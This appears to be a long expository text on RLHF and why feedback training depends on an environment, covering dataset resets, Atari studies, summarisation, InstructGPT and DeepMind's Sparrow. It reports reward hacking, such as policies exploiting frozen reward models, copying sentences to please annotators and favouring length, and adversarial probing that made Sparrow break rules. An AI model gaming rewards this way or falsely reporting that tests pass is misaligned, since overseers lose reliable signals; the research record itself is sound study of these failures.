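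Knowing how the text grows is different from knowing the rules of whatever it describes. When a model solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates, each move adds a few tokens to a list, but the position of the crates depends on the rules of the puzzle. A model that sees only the list has to work out the position itself. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) compares such models with ones that receive the current position before each move. The models given the position scored 76.1 on Sokoban and 97.1 on Sudoku, substantially more than the others. Likewise, a model can write "all tests pass" after a program whether or not they do, and someone has to run the program to find out.

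### Dataset Reset Policy Optimization

PPO normally starts every answer from the prompt and makes no use of free resets. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that uses them. The method first fits a reward model to comparisons, as usual. For each training answer, it then takes an existing text from a dataset, cuts it at a random point and has the current policy write the rest. The reward model scores the result, and a PPO-style update with the usual KL penalty follows. The policy therefore gets practice at finishing good summaries, even those whose openings it would rarely have written itself.

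Their guarantee limits how far the trained policy can fall short of any target policy that they choose for comparison. It assumes that the networks can represent the true reward and the values of the policies met in training. In outline,

shortfall ≤ (√C₁ + √C₂) ε_reward + 2H √C₃ ε_value + optimisation error

H is the length of the text. The error ε_reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√M with M comparisons, and ε_value in proportion to 1/√N with N rollouts per round. C₁ is the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of writing some text and the imitation policy's. C₂ is the same ratio for policies that the KL penalty keeps close to the imitation policy, and C₃ is the ratio for single steps. If the target policy writes a certain summary one time in ten and the imitation policy writes it one time in a thousand, C₁ is at least 100, and it takes at least 100 times as many comparisons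 to keep the C₁ term of the bound as small as it would be with C₁ = 1. If the imitation policy never writes that summary, C₁ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Even with resets, the bound still depends on what the imitation policy can already do.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit summaries from the 2020 project, with models of 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the method's summaries better than the human-written ones 70.2 per cent of the time, against 62.3 per cent for PPO, 52.6 per cent for direct preference optimisation and 31.6 per cent for the imitation policy. PPO and the new method ended at almost the same distance from the imitation policy. The win rate rose, though not steadily, from 60.7 per cent when no answers began with a reset to 68.5 per cent when all did, but the researchers ran each setting only once. GPT-4's judgements may also differ from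 people's. The theory assumes resets to texts by the imitation policy, whereas in the experiments the policy continued human-written summaries, so part of the gain may come from starting in the middle of good human prose.

For real robots, Chang and colleagues suggest running the imitation policy for a while and then switching to the policy being trained. This requires only rollouts that begin at the start of an episode. The robot reaches the right kind of state, but it cannot return to exactly the same state to try again.

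### Why comparisons need a common starting point

Repeatable starts also make judgements easier to interpret. Suppose one *Pong* clip starts with the opponent out of position, an advantage worth 2 on the reward model's scale, and the policy then plays badly and adds 0. Another clip starts level, and the policy plays well and adds 1. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares totals of 2 and 1, and so prefers the worse play with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If both clips had started from the same position, the advantage would have cancelled out and this probability would have been σ(−1) = 0.27. Two summaries of the same article always share a starting point.

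Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could reset the game, so the clips in a comparison generally started from different states. They told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the policy had reached the starting state. The method still worked, probably because the reward model also receives the starting state as input and can learn over many comparisons how much that state affects the outcome.

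Repeating an interaction gets harder as behaviour gets longer. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) considered fixing the starting conditions and asking people to have the same interaction with the robot twice. They decided against it because such control is difficult in settings like robotics and because long interactions diverge even from identical starts. Instead, their annotators marked good and bad moments within a single episode.

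### Borderline cases

A set of prompts supplies only starting situations. That is the whole environment when the model gives a single answer, which is why Ouyang and colleagues could treat InstructGPT's environment as a single step. In a conversation, the environment also includes the user's later replies, which the prompts don't supply.

A reward model scores behavior but does not predict the next state. A developer with a reward model and a collection of driving logs can score every recorded drive, but cannot find out what the road would have looked like after a turn that nobody took. Theorists often count the reward as part of the environment, so "environment access" in their papers can include access to a reward signal. Feedback fine-tuning exists because such a signal is usually unavailable, so it makes more sense to count the reward model as a substitute for the annotators than as part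 of the environment.

A search engine belongs to the environment because its results become part of what the model reads next. The developers do not know its rules and can only send queries and see what comes back. They also cannot reliably reset it, because the same query may return different pages next week. Saving copies of the pages makes a reset possible, but only for queries that somebody has already made.

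A human partner is part of the environment for the same reason, and is even harder to reset, since people remember the first attempt. The Interactive Agents Team avoided this problem by replaying recorded instructions, but a recording cannot answer the robot's questions. The partner may also act as judge, and the two roles are easy to confuse. In the Playhouse, one person gave the robot instructions and raters marked the video afterwards, so replacing the raters with a reward model did not provide a partner for the robot to talk to.

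### The argument in three premises

The case that feedback fine-tuning depends on an environment can now be put precisely.

1. To improve beyond its demonstrations, a policy needs judgements of its own behaviour.
2. To produce that behaviour, it needs something that responds to its actions.
3. That something must be the real environment or a faithful simulator.

If all three are true, a developer with only a fixed record cannot take a policy beyond what the record shows.

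Premise 1 is too strong if it covers every kind of improvement. If developers delete the careless demonstrations before cloning, the policy performs better than the average demonstrator even though no one has watched it act. But the policy still cannot learn anything missing from the demonstrations, and deleting bad examples does not reveal the policy's own mistakes.

The Atari studies give direct evidence for the premise. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, some *Pong* policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and rallied endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new policies found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. Annotators who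 gave fresh comparisons throughout training could mark such behaviour down soon after it appeared.

Swamy and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that a reward model contains no more information about people's wishes than the comparisons it was trained on, and having it score new samples adds none. They prove that under idealised conditions, including reward models and policies of matching expressive power, RLHF and direct training on the comparisons arrive at the same policy. In practice RLHF usually performs better. The explanation they find best supported is that, for many tasks, judging an output is simpler than producing one. A good reward model is then easier to learn from limited data than a good policy, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple reward model. On this view, scoring new behaviour with a fixed reward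 model makes learning easier without adding information. New human judgements do add information, and the *Pong* and *Hero* failures came from no longer collecting them. The premise is therefore better supported for people's judgements than for a reward model's.

Premise 2 has an exception for single actions, because developers can show a driving policy a recorded image, ask which way it would steer and have an instructor judge the answer. But the log contains only the image that followed the human's steering, so if the policy steers differently, developers have no next image to show it. For text, the premise is true but trivial, because producing the next state only means appending a token, which any computer can do.

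Premise 3 depends on the word "faithful", and the early studies barely test that condition. Their policies were trained and tested in the same emulator or physics simulator, so the results did not depend on how well it matched any other environment. Ibarz and colleagues found one mismatch by accident. The black rectangle covering the score was in a slightly different place in the tester's recordings than in the live game, and in the games that relied most on demonstrations, the policy's score fell to zero. Adding noise during training to make the policy less sensitive hurt performance significantly. A person would have thought the two versions were the same game, so a simulator that looks right to people may still not be faithful enough for the policy.

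## Summarisation and instruction following: prompts as the environment

The Atari studies needed an emulator, and the Playhouse needed simulated rooms. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers ran three projects in which the environment was little more than a collection of texts for the model to continue, summarise or answer. The models were much weaker than current ones, but the experiments are still useful because they compare policies before and after feedback, and because the papers describe in detail where the texts came from.

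### Summaries that copied

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In two of them, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote up to 24 more. Annotators chose the happiest of four continuations for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the other. In the remaining two tasks, the model summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

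The style tasks needed little feedback. Annotators preferred the policy trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a policy on a program's score for how positive a text sounded. Annotators preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one 77 per cent of the time.

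For the summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000 comparisons while the policy was training. They fitted a reward model to an initial set and refitted it 19 times as new comparisons arrived. Training paused whenever the annotators fell behind schedule. The reward model could therefore keep learning from the kind of summary the policy was currently writing.

To test whether continuing feedback mattered, the team trained another policy on 60,000 comparisons, all of summaries from the original model. Annotators preferred the policy with continuing feedback 65 per cent of the time on news. On Reddit posts the figure was 64 per cent in the detailed results and 71 per cent in the paper's introduction. This is fairly weak evidence, because the results varied a lot and the team could not repeat its training runs. On Reddit, for example, annotators preferred a policy trained with 30,000 comparisons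 to one trained with 60,000.

Annotators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. The policy achieved this by copying whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. It copied selectively, reproducing the first three words of 28 per cent of all Reddit posts but almost never doing so when a post began with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "so". The original model also skipped these openings, so the policy may not have learned to do so from feedback.

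Copying earned reward partly because copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues had asked annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers themselves checked 30 of the copying policy's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. A policy first trained on human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. It paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names.

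Accuracy alone does not explain why annotators preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators simply checked for copying because it was quick. For the news articles, flaws in the human-written summaries may also partly justify the preference. Stiennon and colleagues later examined 20 cases in which their own annotators strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The summary left out a key point in 13 of these cases, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

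The copying had nothing to do with the environment. The policy could write as many summaries of real posts and articles as the researchers wanted, and training made it better at what annotators rewarded, but not at the part of the task that their judgements left out.

### Collecting judgements in batches

Collecting comparisons during training caused practical problems. Labelling, reward modelling and policy training ran at once, so a fault in any one could stop the others. By the time the team identified a careless annotator, that person's choices might already have influenced the reward model.

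In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward for writing happy continuations. The same error affected the KL penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. Annotators were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested that any annotator should be able to stop a run.

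Stiennon and colleagues therefore sent annotators large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches. They trained the annotators, answered their questions in a chat room and checked how often annotators agreed with researchers. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This revealed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. The team released 64,832 comparisons, which had taken annotators thousands of hours to make.

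The 2020 paper calls this arrangement "offline", which is confusing because the word usually means training on a fixed record without new rollouts. Ziegler and colleagues had used it in a third sense, for the policy trained only on comparisons between the original model's outputs.

| Where "offline" appears | New human judgements | New outputs from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | None once policy training starts | Throughout policy training |
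| Stiennon and colleagues | In batches between training runs | Throughout policy training |
| Reinforcement learning on a fixed record | None | None |

Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote a million summaries in each main training run, and the reward model scored them as they were written. Annotators also judged some of the policies' summaries. The paper lists which models wrote the summaries in each batch, and the entries add up to about 14,700 comparisons, nearly a quarter of the total, that included at least one summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model used for the final policies had therefore learned from judgements of earlier policies trained in the same way. This is weaker than the continuous feedback in the 2019 project, but it still covers the kind of behaviour that reinforcement learning produces.

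The posts came from a public collection of about three million. The researchers removed duplicates, long posts, posts on certain sensitive topics and posts from parts of Reddit that general readers would not understand, which left 287,790. For cloning, each post also needed a suitable human-written summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and only 123,169 had one. For reinforcement learning they used the larger set, because the policy writes its own summaries. They held out about 5 per cent for validation, so a million rollouts covered each remaining post three to four times.

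### What feedback added to the summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to fine-tune models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and measured how often annotators preferred each model's summary to the one written by the Reddit user. Annotators preferred the smaller model's summary 61 per cent of the time and the larger model's about 70 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times the size of the smaller one that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

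Part of this gain came from the feedback policies writing longer summaries, which could include more of the post. The reward model favoured length even more than people did. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

To correct for length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which policies had written the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. They then estimated what the preference would have been if the lengths had been equal. This lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate to about 65 per cent. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the imitation model of the same size.

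Annotators also graded summaries from 1 to 7 without comparing them. They gave full marks to 45 per cent of the larger feedback policy's summaries, 20 per cent of the imitation model's and 23 per cent of the human-written ones. The improvement was greatest in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included.

The 61 and 43 per cent figures show that feedback can take a policy beyond the demonstrations it started from, which is what matters for premise 1. They do not show that comparisons are a better use of annotators' time than demonstrations. Both kinds of model learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written, but the feedback models also drew on thousands of hours of paid work. A fair test would have spent the same hours on writing excellent summaries and then cloned those, which Stiennon and colleagues considered too expensive.

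The policies had trained on a narrow range of texts, since about two thirds of the posts with summaries were about relationships. The researchers still tested them on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles without further training.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion model, imitation on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7-billion model, feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
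| 6.7-billion model, imitation on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| The article's first three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained with feedback on Reddit scored nearly as well as the one trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. Annotators generally gave longer summaries higher grades, so it might have scored better if it had written more. But the first three sentences of the article scored higher than every model in the table and the human-written summaries, which makes this dataset a poor test of writing summaries. The result does support the claim that training with feedback can improve a policy's performance on kinds of text not used in that training, so the starting situations in training don't have to match those in use exactly.

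### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT by applying the same method to almost any request that customers typed. They changed the mix of prompts from stage to stage. Annotators wrote 89 per cent of the roughly 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, and many of these were the same instruction with different examples attached. Customers wrote 80 per cent of the roughly 33,000 prompts for the rankings, and all of the 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

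The customers were trying out earlier InstructGPT models in the Playground, an OpenAI web page for experimenting with models. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal details. Almost half of the prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12 per cent were general questions, 11 per cent were requests for ideas, 8 per cent were chat and only 4 per cent were requests for summaries.

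Each episode in InstructGPT's one-step environment is a single prompt and answer. Training took 256,000 episodes, in 500 batches of 512, and the policy answered each prompt about eight times. Its answers to the same prompt varied because it sampled tokens and changed during training. Answers could be up to about a thousand tokens long, but apart from the KL penalty, the policy received only one score per answer.

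The starting policy for this stage differed slightly from the imitation models the researchers used for comparison. They trained it for two passes through the demonstrations instead of 16 and mixed in some pretraining text, because this helped the reinforcement learning that followed.

Annotators preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 did better when the researchers put a few examples of good answers before the prompt, but annotators still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

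These comparisons combine the effects of imitation and feedback, since the original GPT-3 had received neither. The imitation model is a better baseline for measuring the effect of feedback alone, and annotators preferred InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter imitation model 73 per cent of the time. As with the summaries, the two models didn't receive equal amounts of human work, because InstructGPT also benefited from rankings on 33,000 prompts.

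The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. But these customers had written them for InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and found much the same result. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced some.

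Another comparison shows how much the choice of prompts mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Annotators preferred these models to the imitation model only 30 and 27 per cent of the time, although the imitation model had learned from about 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers suggest two reasons. Public datasets favour tasks a program can mark, such as classification and short-answer questions, which made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, while generating text and ideas made up 57 per cent. It is also hard to make such datasets as varied as real users' requests. The demonstrations differed in quality and style too, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference.

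The improvement took little computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. The 60 petaflop/s-days exclude the annotators' work and the computing needed to serve the earlier models from which the prompts came.

### The cost in other abilities

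In the first experiments, reinforcement learning made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. These included SQuAD and DROP, which test question answering about a passage; HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text; and a test of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss of ability, when it results from training a model to behave as people want, an "alignment tax". They worried that a large loss would encourage developers to use models without this training.

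They reduced the losses by combining each reinforcement learning update with an update on GPT-3's original pretraining text. Writing J(π) for the usual objective, which is the reward minus the KL penalty, the new objective is

J(π) + γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining texts x

The second term is the behavioural cloning objective applied to internet text. It rewards the policy for giving high probability to text that people wrote, and γ sets the term's weight. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every episode, or about two million in all. These examples required no annotators or rollouts.

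Mixing in this text reduced the declines in performance on every test. The model now beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Annotators' preferences hardly changed, so the models kept nearly all the benefit of feedback. "InstructGPT" usually refers to the version trained with this mixture.

Ouyang and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the imitation policy, substantially lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference for the penalty gave similar results. A likely reason is that training measures the penalty only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covers many situations that those prompts don't. If few customers ask for the kind of careful counting that DROP tests, the policy can lose that ability with little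 increase in the penalty.

On this explanation, the losses come partly from the environment. A policy trained on a narrow set of starting situations can get worse elsewhere even if every score it receives is correct. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a much more recent report on training an open language model, describes the same problem. The final stage of RLHF took its prompts from a public collection of conversations. Using all of the prompts made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding, so the developers removed some before the final run.

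### What the prompts provide

All three projects are consistent with premise 2, that a policy can produce behaviour only if something responds to its actions, but they show that this condition is easy to meet for text. With a model and a stock of prompts, the developers could generate as much of the policy's own behaviour as their computing resources allowed. The Reddit project is the clearest case, because more than half of the posts available for reinforcement learning had no suitable human summary. Those posts could not be used for cloning, but the policy could still use them as starting situations.

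*Rufus-Air* follows the same approach. The public collection contains recorded answers and people's preferences between them, but the developers used only its 75,815 remaining prompts for training. The policy wrote new answers, and an existing reward model scored them.

This weakens the conclusion that a developer with only a fixed record cannot take a policy beyond what the record shows. A collection of prompts is also a fixed record, but with a language model and someone or something to judge the answers, a developer can use it to produce and improve behaviour that it doesn't contain. Driving logs can't be used this way because they don't contain the response to a new action.

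OpenAI's prompts reflected what people wanted from its earlier InstructGPT models. If a better model leads people to ask for harder or different things, the old prompts gradually become less representative of how people use it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams treat RLHF as a continuing process and keep updating their preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models.

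By 2025 and 2026, preference training was often one stage among several. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with rewards from programs. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) sets out four reinforcement learning stages, the first three almost entirely on problems with checkable answers and the last on chat and style. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without RLHF, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and for models that carry out tasks. These examples are mostly small or openly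 documented models, so the largest laboratories may work differently.

### What the prompts leave out

A set of prompts represents only the people who wrote them. OpenAI chose the users of its models from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, and over 96 per cent of the prompts were in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these customers did not represent everyone who uses language models or might be affected by them. Testing on new customers from the same source could not show how much this mattered.

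The training carried over to some unfamiliar requests. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, although both were rare in its training data. However, the evidence is a few examples whose prompts the researchers chose to illustrate the point, and the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

Other gaps in the prompts probably led to mistakes. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of pointing out that it is not. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained a false assumption, so the policy was rarely trained to challenge one. They propose deliberately collecting such prompts, which would amount to extending the environment.

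The one-step environment also leaves out what happens after somebody uses an answer. The researchers first asked annotators whether each answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They asked instead about things visible in the text, such as violent content or bad advice. These questions are easier to answer, but they cannot show whether a customer sent the email the model drafted, or what the recipient did next.

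A model cannot answer some requests without first interacting with something outside itself. One of the paper's sample prompts asks the model to look up "cowboy" on Google and give the results. The environment contained no search engine, so the policy could only state that it could not search or invent results. Annotators could penalise invented results if they noticed them, but their feedback could not give the policy practice at searching.

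Conversations have a similar problem. A chat prompt contains the conversation so far, and the policy writes one reply. In their instructions for the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators that asking for clarification is helpful when a request is too confusing. But in training, the episode ended after the policy's reply, even if that reply was a clarifying question.

Suppose a user asks for "a letter to my landlord" without saying what it should be about. A letter based on a guess might be suitable 40 per cent of the time, and one written after asking a question might be suitable 90 per cent of the time. In the one-step environment, the reward model has to compare a finished letter with a question, because the letter that would follow the question has not been written. The reward model can learn from annotators that questions are sometimes good, but the policy is never trained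 to use the reply. Producing the later letter during training requires a person or a program to answer the question.

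## Dialogue: the other speaker as part of the environment

A model that asks a question can learn to use the answer only if somebody answers. In a conversation, the next state consists of everything said so far, the policy's reply and whatever the other person writes back. If x_h is the conversation before the policy's h-th reply y_h, and u_h is the user's response, the probability of the whole exchange is

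P(conversation) = Π π(y_h | x_h) × P(u_h | x_h, y_h)

Developers can calculate the first factor from the policy, but they have no formula for the second, which describes how a person reacts.

Training doesn't require a formula for how likely the user is to give each reply. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the policy's replies and the user's replies. PPO and similar methods use the derivative of the logarithm of this probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the user's terms drop out because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. The user's terms also cancel in the KL penalty. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that the divergence between two policies over whole conversations is the sum of their divergences at each reply, averaged over the conversations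 that the first policy has. Developers therefore need only samples of what users say, but each sample takes up a person's time, and developers cannot return a person to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different reply.

Like driving logs, recorded conversations are a poor substitute for live interaction, because the user was responding to what an earlier model said. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of simulated users as stand-ins for people, notes that older tests scored a model's single response to a human-written history, which failed to capture how well the model handled a whole conversation.

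### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which DeepMind built to answer questions and follow-up questions. The researchers started with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They gave it a hand-written prompt containing a sample conversation between a user and a well-behaved assistant, and the model continued the dialogue in the same manner.

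The researchers wanted Sparrow's replies to be helpful, correct and harmless, and divided these aims into 23 rules. For example, Sparrow should not make threatening statements, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. Each rule was short enough for an annotator to understand without reading the others.

Annotators had two tasks. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several continuations, which then became part of the conversation. A model wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns, and annotators chose between versions of each. In the second task, each annotator saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it in conversation, and reported whether it had. The other speaker in this task was a real person, who could say anything.

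Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the replies that annotators had preferred, along with its replies from probing conversations that annotators had rated at least "good" and in which it had broken no rule. Unlike in InstructGPT's imitation stage, people mostly selected the examples instead of writing them.

Glaese and colleagues then trained two kinds of reward model. The preference reward model scores replies to predict which one annotators would choose. The researchers added a random reply from elsewhere in the data to each comparison, which helped the model learn to penalise off-topic replies. The rule reward model takes a conversation and one rule as input, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule at any point. Focusing on specific rules made better use of the data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this kind of model scored 0.85 at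 detecting whether a conversation broke any rule, while a single classifier for harm in general, trained on the same conversations, scored 0.77.

Sparrow could also search Google. It wrote a query in the role of another participant in the conversation, and a program sent the query to Google and added a passage of up to 500 characters from one of the results to the conversation. Sparrow then answered. Annotators saw the passage beside the answer and judged whether it supported Sparrow's claims. They usually chose among four replies, two with evidence and two without, so the model also learned from their choices when to search.

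The reinforcement learning stage started from the fine-tuned model and used advantage actor-critic, which learns from advantages as PPO does but without clipping. The reward for an assistant's reply combined its preference score, the average of its rule scores and small programmed rewards for correct format and brevity. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the initial model. Each episode was a single statement, with the reward given at the end.

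### Where Sparrow's conversations came from

Each episode began with an unfinished conversation from one of four sources.

| Source | Who wrote the user's turns |
|---|---|
| ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit | Reddit users |
| Conversations with annotators, cut off at a random point | Annotators |
| Adversarial questions | Chinchilla, prompted to write them |
| Sparrow's earlier training conversations | Sparrow, playing the user, after an opening from another source |

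If Sparrow's statement had the right format and scored above a minimum, the program added it to the conversation and returned the longer conversation to the pool, up to a limit of 12 statements per conversation. Sparrow could then write the next turn in a later episode, as either the user or the assistant. A conversation could therefore grow over many episodes, even though each episode trained Sparrow on only one statement.

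This gave Sparrow practice at continuing conversations that its own replies had shaped, as DAgger gives a driving policy practice in situations that its own driving led to. But the minimum score kept Sparrow's worst replies out of the pool, so it probably got less practice at recovering from them.

Sparrow's simulated user was unusually pleasant to talk to. Its prompt described a deeply curious person who asks natural follow-up questions. Training rewarded the user's turns with the same preference model as the assistant's, which pushed the user's turns towards what annotators liked to read. Real users aren't rewarded this way, and can be vague, bored or rude. The adversarial questions made up for some of this difference.

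What the other speaker said during training clearly affected how often policies broke rules. Policies trained only on the preference reward became more popular with annotators but broke more rules. Adding adversarial conversations to the starting situations reduced violations, even with the same reward. Adding the rule reward also reduced them, and combining the two changes gave the lowest violation rate.

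### Sparrow's results

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, annotators judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78 per cent of the time. This version of Sparrow wrote eight replies, half of them with evidence, and showed the one the reward models scored highest. The prompted model that searched every time reached 61 per cent. A fuller comparison suggests that reinforcement learning explains only a little of the gain.

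| Training | Without choosing among eight | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70% | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

The difference between 76 and 78 per cent is within the margin of error. The reward models and the search engine were therefore already enough to produce most of the improvement, provided the system could write eight replies each time.

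A supported answer can still be false if the source is wrong. The researchers checked 100 conversations in which annotators had asked Sparrow their own factual questions without trying to elicit errors, and found that about 80 per cent of its answers were true or mostly true.

Annotators who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations, a lower rate than for the prompted models. Reinforcement learning combined with best-of-eight selection gave the best results of the versions tested on both preference and resistance to probing, but it did not help with the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect annotators' well-being. They also suspect that Sparrow found web pages that supported bad answers, and that annotators who had never done the probing task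 did not notice that some of the replies they preferred broke a rule.

The way the system combines its scores may contribute too. To choose among eight replies, it uses

score = σ(preference − average preference) × geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule

Suppose a reply has only a 0.1 chance of following one of the 23 rules and is certain to follow the other 22. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.1^(1/23) = 0.90. If the reply's preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66. This is higher than the 0.50 given to a reply that follows every rule but has an average preference score.

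Training also made some biases worse. The researchers scored bias from 0, where the model favours and challenges stereotypes equally often, to 1, where it always favours them. On Winogender, a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On questions that did not contain enough information to answer, it rose in 10 of 11 categories, and from 0.05 to 0.10 on average. Much of the second increase seems to have occurred because the trained model said less often that it didn't know. Sparrow's rules forbade stereotypes, but annotators judged conversations one at a time, and this kind of bias shows up only across many answers that each look harmless.

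### A reply that makes the next turn worse

Each of Sparrow's episodes ended after one statement, so the reward for a reply didn't reflect what happened later in the conversation. If a user asks for "a letter to my landlord", the model can guess and write a complaint about a broken boiler, or it can ask what the letter is about. A reward model trained on single replies might give the complete letter 0.7 and the question 0.4.

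The model's guess is right 40 per cent of the time. In those cases, the user asks for a small change and the final letter earns 0.9. The other 60 per cent of the time, the user has to explain that the letter is about a deposit. The model patches its draft but leaves in a sentence about the boiler, and the letter earns 0.5. If the model asks a question instead of guessing, the user explains what is needed and the letter earns 0.9.

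| First reply | Score of first reply | Average score of final letter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.7 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 | 1.36 |
| Question | 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training on the first column multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20. Training on the final letter multiplies the odds of asking by exp(0.24 / 0.1), or about 11. Adding up the scores for every turn still favours guessing, because the model gets credit for an impressive draft the user didn't want. In Sparrow's training, the user's complaint could have started a new episode, and the policy could have learned to answer it well, but nothing would have lowered the score of the letter that provoked the complaint.

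*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a simulated user wanted a Python function to split a text file into words. One model wrote the function immediately, but made it remove punctuation and common words too, which the user hadn't asked for. Another model first asked about the details. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the first model's reply. The simulated user later corrected the first model's assumptions, but that model's final code still failed, while the second model's code passed every test.

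### Training on whole conversations

Annotators could instead compare two finished conversations that began with the same request. Shani and colleagues build a method on such comparisons, called multi-turn preference optimisation. They look for a policy that does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons, allowing for the KL penalty. Each update is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(αη) × π_old(y | x)^(1 − αη) × exp(η Q(x, y))

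Here α sets the strength of the KL penalty and η sets the size of the update. Q(x, y) is the probability that a conversation continuing from reply y will be preferred to one that the current policy conducts from the beginning, minus future penalties. If αη = 1, the old policy drops out and the formula becomes the one for π*, with Q replacing the reward and α replacing β. Q depends on how the other speaker will respond, so estimating it requires conversations that continue past the reply.

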